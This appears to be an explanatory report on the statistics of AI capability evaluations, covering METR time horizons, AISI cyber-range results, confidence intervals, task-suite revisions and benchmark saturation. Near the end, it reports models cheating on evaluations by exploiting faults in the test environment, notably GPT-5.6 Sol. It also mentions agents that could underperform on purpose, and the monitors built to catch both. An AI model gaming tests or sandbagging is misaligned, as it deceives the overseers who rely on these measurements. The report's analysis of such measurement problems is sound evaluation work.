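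To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-stage task, testers would need about 1,200 failed tests if each failure resets all progress, and about 16 million if progress is kept. Long software work is usually closer to the second case, since a failed change rarely destroys everything that already works.

These limits apply only if the agent cannot skip a stage or take another route, and Højmark and colleagues' results cast doubt on this for many tasks. The success rates that testers measure from prepared starting points must also be at least as high as the agent's rates in real use, whatever has happened in earlier attempts. An agent that learns from its failures would break this second condition, as would one whose attempts all succeed or fail for a shared reason. Testers cannot tell from the tests whether it holds. The work is a recent preprint, and nobody has formally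 verified its computer-assisted result.

### Partial progress on cyber ranges

AISI's cyber ranges also divide a long task into steps, but AISI starts each run at the beginning and measures how far the agent gets. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. By then, AISI estimated that the range would take a person 20 hours, up from 14 hours in its earlier study. A later version of the same model did better in May, and GPT-5.5 also completed the range.

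The standard error formula works poorly for so few runs, so the intervals below use an exact method. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower limit is the true success rate at which an agent would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

| Agent | Range | Completed runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
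| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as often as the April version, but this is weak evidence of improvement. If both versions had the same true success rate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The later version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which the April version had failed. Even ten failures in ten attempts would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 31%, so the first success on a range does not necessarily mean a sudden gain in ability. AISI describes the later version's cyber results as stronger, citing its completion of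 both ranges.

More runs would narrow these intervals at a modest cost. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that a run using its full budget of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Measuring a 30% success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 80 runs, which would cost roughly $7,000. The result would still apply only to one cyber range without active defenders.

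### Why average steps do not predict completion

Agents that never finish a task all have a completion rate of zero, so AISI also reports the average number of steps completed. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

But Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps was not typical of its runs, because three of the ten completed all 32 steps. The other seven averaged about 18, not far above the average for Opus 4.6. Ten runs can also average 22 steps with very different completion rates. None would finish if they all stalled at step 22, but the average would be the same if six finished and four stalled at step 7.

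Estimating a completion rate from the average number of steps completed requires a model of where runs fail. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the run, an average of 22 steps would imply a 46% chance of finishing, and an average of 16 would imply 22%. Mythos Preview completed 3 of its 10 runs, which is compatible with a 46% chance. Opus 4.6 completed none of its 10, which would happen about 9% of the time if its chance were 22%. Ten runs per model are too few to reject the assumption that steps are equally hard from these averages alone.

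The ranges also provide evidence that steps are unequal. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model AISI tested. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. An extrapolation from its first seven steps would have badly overestimated how far it would get. AISI notes that the step counts can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

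Success at an early stage can be a poor guide to final success in other cyber tests too. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches in which two teams of AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. Of the 46 teams, 13 passed the first stage of the attack, but only one reached the last. The exact confidence interval for that final success rate is under 0.1% to 11.5%. The matches lasted only 15 minutes, so some teams may have run out of time.

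Splitting complete runs into stages after the fact does not make the estimated completion rate more precise. Suppose ten runs begin a task, eight pass the first stage, five pass the second and three finish. Multiplying the success rates at each stage gives

8/10 × 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/10,

which is just the share of runs that finished. The intermediate counts cancel out. The milestone method gains precision from the extra runs that it starts at later stages, and AISI's step counts don't include any such runs.

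Starting runs from later stages of the task would also help explain failures. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of Cooling Tower that involves ordinary computer systems, before reaching the industrial equipment. AISI points out that its failure on the range is therefore not evidence that it is bad at attacking industrial systems. Runs that started past that point would have measured that ability separately, although a prepared starting point could be easier or harder than one the agent had reached itself.

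Even the count of completed steps can be misleading if an agent finds an unintended shortcut. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Requiring every step in order would exclude many such shortcuts, but it would also exclude legitimate solutions the designers had not thought of, as it did in Højmark and colleagues' experiment. Testers have to read the records of individual runs to tell shortcuts from legitimate solutions.

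## How few long tasks limit the estimate

METR's current suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and AISI's narrow cyber suite has six. Researchers can run an agent on these tasks as often as they can afford, but they learn little from the extra runs about how the agent would do on long tasks outside the suites.

### Four sources of error

An agent's observed success rate at a given task length can differ from its rate on new tasks of that length for four reasons:

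- The same agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next.
- A different selection of tasks would have been easier or harder for it.
- A family that happens to suit the agent can add several successes at once.
- Some human times are wrong, so a task that METR lists at eight hours may really take three.

The first three add up as in Miller's formula, with one more term for families. With F families, m tasks in each and K runs per task,

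variance of the average = V(family)/F + V(task)/(Fm) + V(run)/(FmK).

V(family) is the variance between families, V(task) is the variance between tasks in the same family, and V(run) is the variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs still reduce only the V(run) term.

METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of tasks of around two hours and never solved another third. If it has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining tasks, roughly two-thirds of the variance in a single result comes from the task and one-third from the run. Suppose that half of the task's share comes from the task's family. The table shows the standard error for a suite with about as many tasks as METR has long ones, and how that error changes when the suite is enlarged in different ways.

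| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 families of 3 tasks, 6 runs each | 180 | 10.8 points |
| Same tasks, 12 runs each | 360 | 10.7 points |
| Same tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | 10.5 points |
| 10 families of 6 tasks, 6 runs each | 360 | 10.0 points |
| 20 families of 3 tasks, 6 runs each | 360 | 7.6 points |

Doubling the number of runs per task barely reduces the error, while using the same number of additional runs on new task families cuts it by almost a third. The formula leaves out errors in human completion times because they affect which task length a result is assigned to. More runs don't reduce those errors either.

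### How much repeated runs add

Many repeated runs in METR's data are redundant. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of agent-task pairs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected. The expected figure already includes predictable agreement, such as a strong agent passing a one-minute task every time. The excess comes from pairs where the success curve predicts mixed results but the agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails.

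If ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task, K runs of that task are worth

K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

runs on separate, unrelated tasks. In the GPT-5 example, ρ is two-thirds. Six runs of one task are then worth about 1.4 runs on separate tasks, and even unlimited runs are worth only 1.5.

When METR changed software platforms, it ran five models on the original tasks on both. This allows a direct check because the two sets of results differ in the runs and the scaffold but not in the tasks.

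| Model | First 50% horizon | 95% interval | Second 50% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 4.2 to 18.1 | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 29 to 94 | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 49 to 171 | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 56 to 247 | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 104 to 1,285 | 270 minutes | −7% |

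For Opus 4.5, the second estimate was only 19 minutes lower than the first, although the top of the first interval was 12 times as high as the bottom. Most of that interval's width comes from the choice of tasks, which was the same for both estimates. The changes for GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 are large enough to matter, but the scaffold caused at least part of the change for GPT-4o.

### Six successes out of six

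Suppose an agent attempts six long tasks once each and solves them all. If the six are a random sample of such tasks, its success rate on new ones could still be well below 100%. An agent with a true rate of p solves all six with probability p⁶, and this reaches 5% when

p = 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61.

The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore about 61%. A single failure would lower it to 42%. The bound rises slowly as the number of tasks grows, even if the agent solves every one.

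| Tasks, all solved | 95% lower bound on the rate for new tasks |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 31 | 91% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

METR's original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so even solving all of them could not have shown that an agent's success rate at that length was much above 80%. One of the original paper's authors, writing for METR, thought a 99% horizon would need about 300 tasks in each range of lengths, which is close to the number in the last row.

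Running each of the six tasks six times doesn't raise the lower bound much. If the agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, 36 successes count as only six independent results, and the bound is still 61%. It would be 92% if all 36 results were independent. If the six tasks come from two families, and the agent solves either all or none of the tasks in each family, there are only two independent results and the bound drops to 22%.

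Treating the tasks as a random sample of long tasks is also an assumption. Researchers choose tasks that they can write down, score automatically and have a person check, and an agent may do better on those than on long tasks in general. A confidence interval calculated from the six results would not account for that difference.

### How the bootstrap works

METR's resampling method, a hierarchical bootstrap, imitates the drawing of new tasks. For each agent separately, the procedure has five steps:

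1. Draw 79 families at random from the suite's 79, returning each one before the next draw. Some families come up more than once, and on average about 37% don't come up at all.
2. From each family drawn, draw as many tasks as it contains, in the same way.
3. From each task drawn, draw as many runs as the agent made.
4. Recalculate the family weights, fit a success curve to the resulting data, and record its time horizon.
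5. Repeat the first four steps many times (Kwa and colleagues used 10,000) and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

The procedure draws whole task families first because an AI that succeeds or fails at one task in a family tends to do the same on the others. If the procedure drew tasks individually, nine versions of one puzzle would count as nine separate pieces of evidence.

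It also explains why the intervals for strong agents extend so far upward. Suppose an agent's only failures on very long tasks are in three task families. About 5% of the redrawn data sets will include none of the three, and in those sets the curve can stay high well beyond the longest task. Only 2.5% of the horizons lie above the reported upper limit, so these sets alone can determine it.

The interval covers random variation between runs and the choice of tasks and task families, as far as the existing suite represents them. It leaves out errors in the human completion times, the choice of fitted curve, and any difference between METR's tasks and real work. It is also too wide to predict how much a horizon would change if METR reran the same tasks, because it includes the uncertainty from choosing new ones.

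When there are only a few tasks, bootstrap intervals can be too narrow because resampling can't produce a failure that isn't in the data. If an agent solves all six tasks in a set, every resampled set contains only successes, so the interval for its average success rate runs from 100% to 100%. With only five independent task families, the bootstrap also understates the variance of a simple average by about a fifth.

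### Overlapping intervals

An April 2026 critique, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that METR's test can't distinguish models whose abilities clearly differ, such as GPT-4 and the much later and more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because their intervals overlap substantially. A METR researcher replied in the comments that the differences between models are generally significant, because most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite, which is the same for all models.

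Overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether two models differ. If a suite contains unusually hard tasks, both models score too low, and much of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. With that correlation, the standard error of the difference between two models' average scores is about half what it would be if each model had attempted a separate sample of tasks.

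To take advantage of this, a bootstrap has to keep all the models' results on a task together. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of agents on visual software engineering, includes every model's results whenever it redraws a task, then recalculates the differences between models. It also repeats the analysis with whole families of tasks. Its web section has nine families, and its game section treats each of 12 source games as a family. METR's bootstrap handles each model separately, so its published intervals can't be used to calculate the uncertainty in a difference between models.

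Shared tasks help less when two agents have very different horizons, because the tasks that determine one agent's horizon are too easy or too hard to help much in estimating the other's. METR's author is more cautious than the reply in the comments, describing the error bars for comparisons as only "a bit smaller". He sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

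### What a few tasks can do to a horizon

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon narrowed when the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The lower limit moved less, from 1/2.6 of the estimate to 1/1.9. The upper limit probably tightened more because any long task that the agent fails keeps the curve from staying high. The newer interval is still wide, from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes.

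The number of tasks in the suite is a poor guide to how precisely a strong agent's horizon can be estimated. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that very short tasks add almost no information. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds on 98% of the 82 tasks, out of 228, that take less than four minutes, and on 94% of tasks that take between 16 minutes and about an hour. The argument slightly understates the information from the short tasks. Under a logistic curve with a known slope, the information from a task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. One task that the agent solves half the time therefore provides about as much information as 13 tasks that it solves 98% of the time, and the 82 short tasks together provide as much as six or seven tasks that it solves half the time. But METR also has to estimate the slope, so a few failures on short tasks can add hours to the estimated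 horizon.

Another critic made a similar point about the original suite in December 2025. Only 14 of its tasks took between one and four hours, and the best models' horizons had been in that range for most of the year. Six of the 14 took more than two hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none of them. By the same calculation as for six successes, zero out of six is compatible with a true success rate as high as 39%. The critic argued that solving one or two more tasks in the one-to-four-hour range could noticeably raise a model's horizon, and that a developer could train for these tasks because their topics are public.

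The following month, the METR author largely accepted the criticism as it applies to individual models. He thought the suite had originally been large enough, but that the lack of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem. In his view, the important result was the long-run trend, which had held up.

The trend is indeed much less sensitive. Between GPT-2's two seconds and o3's 110 minutes, the horizon doubled nearly 12 times. An error of a factor of two in o3's horizon would add or remove one doubling, changing the estimated doubling time by less than 10%. But in the nine months after METR published its paper, horizons grew about sixfold, or 2.6 doublings, so an error of one doubling would be more than a third of that growth. The 14-task criticism therefore does little to weaken the claim that horizons grew exponentially over six years, but it is a strong objection to claims about whether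 growth sped up within a single year.

Barry's analysis for METR gives the clearest example of a few tasks changing a horizon estimate. He recalculated the horizons without the 34 public tasks to check whether models benefited from having seen them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, the set of five eight-hour research problems. Opus 4.5 had solved one of the five in every run. On the other four, its success rates were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, while Opus 4.6 scored 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench problems require the agent to optimise something, and Opus 4.6 seems especially good at that.

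Barry suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter. Neither figure is wrong. Whether Opus 4.6 has a horizon of seven hours or twelve depends on what share of eight-hour tasks should be optimisation problems, and METR has never defined its target mix of tasks precisely enough to settle that. The bootstrap probably doesn't fully capture this dependence. METR's task names suggest that each RE-Bench problem is its own family, in which case the bootstrap treats the five as unrelated even though one skill seems to help with all of them.

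### Errors in human time near the end of the suite

Errors in the listed human times distort a 50% horizon estimate most at the top of a suite's range. In the middle of the range, the effects of overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel. Among the tasks with the longest listed times, overestimates are more common, because there are many more medium-length tasks to overestimate than extremely long ones to underestimate.

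Suppose that a suite's true task lengths centre on one hour, with 80% of them between eight minutes and eight hours, and that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the truth, as METR found. A task estimated at 24 hours would then typically take about 9 hours. If one person had instead completed the task in 24 hours, its true length would typically be about 13 hours. If three successful timings had averaged 24 hours, it would typically be about 19 hours.

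Most of these "24-hour" tasks are actually shorter, so an agent that completes half of them gets a 50% horizon that is too long. An agent with a 30-minute horizon is hardly affected, because its horizon depends on much shorter tasks. Barry's adjustment for these errors did not substantially change the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

Barry tried two ways of estimating the effect. The simpler one was to cap every listed time at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which he took as evidence that gross overestimates of long tasks weren't responsible for the high figures. This evidence is fairly weak, because the capped suite has no data above eight hours, so any horizon beyond that depends on the shape of the curve.

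The other method was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", the technique behind his adjusted horizons for Opus 4.6. At each level of added error, Barry created 200 altered copies of the data. He gave estimated times larger random errors than timed ones, and smaller errors to tasks that several people had completed. He then modelled the average change in the horizon as

horizon with added error = observed horizon × e^(bλ).

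Here λ is the variance of the added error divided by the variance of the error already in the data, and b is estimated from the simulations. Setting λ to −1 extrapolates to data with no error. For Opus 4.6, doubling the error variance lengthened the horizon by a little over half on average, so removing the error should shorten the horizon by about 36%.

The results varied widely around the average. When Barry doubled the error, the horizon rose by between 0 and 150% in 95% of the altered copies. Reversing those two extremes gives a corrected horizon between just under 5 hours and about 12 hours, so Barry can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. The extrapolation assumes that removing error has the opposite effect to adding it, which nobody can check without accurate times.

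The choice of tasks and the correction for human time can also compound. Using only the private tasks lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from the original 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, and the SIMEX correction lowers it further to 5 hours 20 minutes. Together, these two defensible decisions cut the estimate by more than half without any change in the agent's results.

A systematic error in the human times could also distort the trend. The METR author reports that independent errors in those times had little effect. But his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no timings, so if METR consistently over- or underestimated how long those tasks take people, it could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

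### Getting more from a small suite

New families of long tasks would help most. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* calls the shortage easy to fix and asks why METR hasn't paid for more. In the comments, METR staff replied that money isn't the only obstacle. Researchers had already spent several years of combined work timing humans on HCAST and RE-Bench, and the timings were still incomplete. METR staff expect the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially with length. METR also worked with Epoch, an AI research organisation, to make a set of long tasks called MirrorCode, but the tasks were less representative of METR's existing suite than it had hoped, and models could already solve some of them before the set was finished.

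Better human times would reduce the bias for the longest tasks, but people would have to finish those tasks. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of METR's tasks as lacking a usable human time. As an alternative, METR is exploring having AI systems judge a task's difficulty, after calibrating their judgements against tasks that people have completed. This would be far cheaper, but the calibration would be least certain for the longest tasks, because there are few human times to compare with.

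Statisticians can also get more out of existing results by pooling them. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) proposes doing this with hierarchical Bayesian models. Such a model estimates a success rate for each group of tasks and how much the groups vary, then pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average. Estimates for groups with little data move the most. Suppose an agent solves both tasks in one group, and the estimated success rate across the other groups is 50%. If the model gives the other groups as much weight as two additional tasks, its estimate for this group is 75% instead of 100%.

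Pooling avoids absurd conclusions, such as certainty that the success rate is 100%, but it adds assumptions about how the groups vary. In simulations in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a hierarchical model's 94% intervals contained the true success rate only about 80% of the time. Such a model also can't supply information about a kind of long task that is missing from the suite.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free program meant to reduce wasted runs by determining, during a test, where more runs are worthwhile. After each batch of results, it calculates a credible interval for each task and each group of tasks, meaning a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability if the statistical model is right. It stops collecting results once the interval is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the program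 treats the interval as five times as wide, which gives rare successes more chance to appear.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, most with 200 questions and ten attempts at each. He let every test run to the end and recorded when the program would have stopped it. Stopping then would have saved 57 to 97% of the attempts, and 59 to 84% in the three settings with pass-or-fail scoring. The scores would have changed by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. However, the tests used exam questions and writing tasks, and Pilditch expects smaller savings in tests with fewer questions or attempts.

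The program's savings also can't make up for a shortage of tasks. Pilditch's target was a 97% interval no more than five points wide. If an agent's results on long tasks varied as much as GPT-5's did in the earlier example, an interval that allows for the choice of tasks would need about 1,250 unrelated tasks to be that narrow, however many runs the agent made. With 31 tasks, it would still be about 32 points wide. Sampling would probably stop because the interval was no longer shrinking. That would be the right decision, but the success rate would remain almost as uncertain as before.

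The money saved wouldn't pay for many new tasks, either. AISI estimates that one of its most expensive cyber tests costs $85 per run. At that price, six runs on each of 31 long tasks would cost about $16,000. METR spent more than $150,000 just on timing people for its original suite.

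## What happens when the task set changes or is nearly solved

Adding long tasks narrows the confidence intervals, but it also changes the mix of tasks used to measure a time horizon. When METR replaced version 1.0 of its task suite with version 1.1 in January 2026, two models' time horizons changed by more than half, although the models were the same.

### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 of those it kept. The additions were all HCAST tasks that METR had left out of its original paper and that later passed its quality checks. Of the 53 updates, 27 changed a task's definition, 13 changed its human time, and 13 changed both. In total, METR changed or removed 68 of its 170 original tasks (40%), mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily exploit a loophole. The other 102 original tasks are unchanged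 and make up fewer than half of the new suite.

METR re-estimated horizons for 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. The oldest, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The table gives the 50% horizons, in minutes, of seven models that METR measured with both versions. All figures predate the March 2026 correction.

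| Model | Version 1.0 (95% interval) | Version 1.1 (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
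| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

METR changed its software platform at the same time, but that explains little of the difference. It ran three models on the new tasks on both platforms, and each model's horizon differed by no more than three minutes between platforms. On the old platform, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old tasks and 116 with the new ones. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

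Because the older models' horizons fell and the recent ones rose, the trend became steeper. The doubling time measured from 2023 onward dropped from 165 days to 131, which raises the growth in horizons from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. Measured from 2024 onward, it dropped from 109 days to 89. Measured from 2019 onward, it stayed at 196 days, but METR had to use version 1.0 horizons for the three oldest models, so that trend line combines results from two suites.

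The revision had the opposite effect on the most recent gain between models. In version 1.0, Claude Opus 4.5 had 2.1 times the horizon of GPT-5, which came out about three months earlier. In version 1.1, it had only 1.5 times the horizon. Measured progress over those months was therefore slightly more than one doubling with the old suite and slightly more than half a doubling with the new one.

METR considers version 1.1 an improvement that justifies a slight change in what it measures. The new suite has better tasks and more long ones, but METR has no fixed rule for which tasks belong in it, so these advantages don't establish which trend is closer to the truth. METR concluded from the revision that it needs to define the task distribution more carefully.

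### Why the old intervals are a weak check

Most of the new horizons fall within the old 95% intervals. The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023, 131 days, also falls within the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but only barely. The old estimate of 165 days is just outside the new interval of 107 to 161 days.

METR's intervals describe how much an estimate would vary if researchers drew an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions share many tasks, so their results should agree more closely than that. For a simple average over independent tasks, the variance of the difference between two suites is

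V × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ − 2c/(n₁n₂)),

where V is the variance between tasks, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the suites, and c is the number of tasks they share. With 170 and 228 tasks and 102 in common, the typical difference is about 70% of what it would be for two separate suites. If the 53 updated tasks also count as shared, it is about 47%. Time horizons aren't simple averages, but the same reasoning applies to them.

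A change in a model's horizon can be surprising between two overlapping task suites even if it would be unremarkable between two separate ones. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is the clearest case, because its new horizon of 3.6 minutes is below the lower limit of the old interval. A different mix of tasks is a more likely explanation than chance. To test this properly, researchers would have to resample the shared tasks together, refit the horizon for both suites each time, and measure the spread of the differences.

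### What happens at the ceiling

A task suite reaches its ceiling when agents solve nearly all of its hardest tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and harder ones it can't to bracket its ability. If an agent solved every task, METR's formula would give no finite horizon, because the fit would keep improving as the horizon grew. With only a few failures, the estimate is finite but may depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

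Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks and 93% of one-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at 88 hours. If the agent instead succeeded on 97% of the one-hour tasks, the curve would be steeper and reach 50% at 32 hours. Both horizons are longer than any task in version 1.1, so the choice between them would depend only on the agent's results on one-hour tasks.

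METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described version 1.1 as "nearly saturated" soon after its release. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the suite's near-saturation and does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR (2026) also found that results became more sensitive to analytic choices as the suite approached its ceiling. For example, the March 2026 correction changed recent models' horizons more than those of earlier models.

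METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but the interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the true horizon could be well below 16 hours. METR also added a notice to its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Solving all five would show, at 95% confidence, only that an agent's success rate on such tasks is above 55%.

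The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap almost entirely. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. The suite could still show that these models were better than those of a year earlier, but no longer by how much.

AISI reached the same point in May 2026 with a different suite. Mythos Preview solved the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit it uses to keep results comparable. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate time horizons.

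The suite's longest task takes 12 hours, so the suite can't show how quickly success would fall on longer ones. AISI uses an 80% horizon, which makes the shortage of hard tasks a bigger problem. Six solved tasks can establish only that the success rate is at least about 61%, so they don't show by themselves that the 80% horizon is longer than eight hours.

### How to score a run that cheats

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. It calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

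| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

When an agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a moderate disagreement about that rate leads to a large one about the agent's time horizon. Suppose an agent makes ten runs at tasks of one length, and four succeed honestly, two fail honestly and four cheat. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 67% if researchers discard them, and 80% if they count as successes. If the success curve has a slope of 0.6, the horizon is about six times as long under the second rule as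 under the first, and about 20 times as long under the third as under the first. METR's own figures differ by similar factors.

Each rule suits a different question. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent does the work as specified, but it underestimates the agent's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the agent credit for finding a fault in the test, which may have little to do with the length of the task. Discarding the runs is neutral only if the agent cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs overstate its ability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the cheating runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

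METR's standard rule is the best of the three for someone who wants to know whether an agent will deliver usable work. But METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording influence how often an agent cheats, so the rule's result still depends on the test's instructions. To judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of other models, METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

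All three rules apply only to cheating that somebody detects. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. Any cheating they miss still counts as success and lengthens the horizon. An agent could also shorten the horizon by deliberately doing badly. METR has worked on automated monitors for both problems.

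### Faulty and leaked tasks

A faulty task can make an agent look worse than it is if the scoring program rejects correct answers, or better than it is if the task has a loophole. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration error in Zero Energy, AISI's newest cyber range, gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Two models solved the range and an older one failed every time. Comparing them is still informative if all three had the same advantage, but the range was easier than its design suggests.

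Faults that make tasks impossible matter most when agents solve nearly all of a suite. If 3% of the tasks are impossible, they account for 6% of the failures of an agent that fails half the suite, but 60% of the failures of an agent that fails 5%. Repairing such tasks raises the strong agent's score but barely changes the weak agent's, because the weak agent would usually fail the repaired versions too. Repairs may therefore have contributed to the rise in recent models' horizons in January 2026, alongside the new tasks.

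SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 software repair tasks, had both faulty tasks and leaked ones. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than the published one. Epoch, the research organisation that worked with METR on MirrorCode, rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

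METR's suite is less exposed to leaks because most of its tasks are secret. Many cyber tests use publicly known weaknesses, so a model may solve them partly by recalling what it has read, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026). A task can also become easier after its release, without any change to its files, if someone publishes the unknown weakness that an agent is meant to find.

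The security company Irregular ties every evaluation in its FrontierCyber benchmark to a dated snapshot of the systems, goals and scoring rules, to try to keep comparisons valid. A snapshot can keep the software fixed, but a later model's training data may include descriptions of the software's weaknesses. Because nobody has solved the challenges, Irregular also has to estimate the difficulty of each one in advance and then check the estimate against the models' results.

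### Longer and harder replacements

In May 2026, AISI announced new and improved cyber ranges and the addition of active defences. By July, its narrow cyber suite had 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result.

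AISI then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger protections than The Last Ones and no planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore near the ceiling of one range and at the floor of the other, and the two newer models were already at the ceiling of the harder one. A single all-or-nothing task can separate agents only around its own level of difficulty. Time and cost can still distinguish agents with identical success rates, as they do for the two newer models. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

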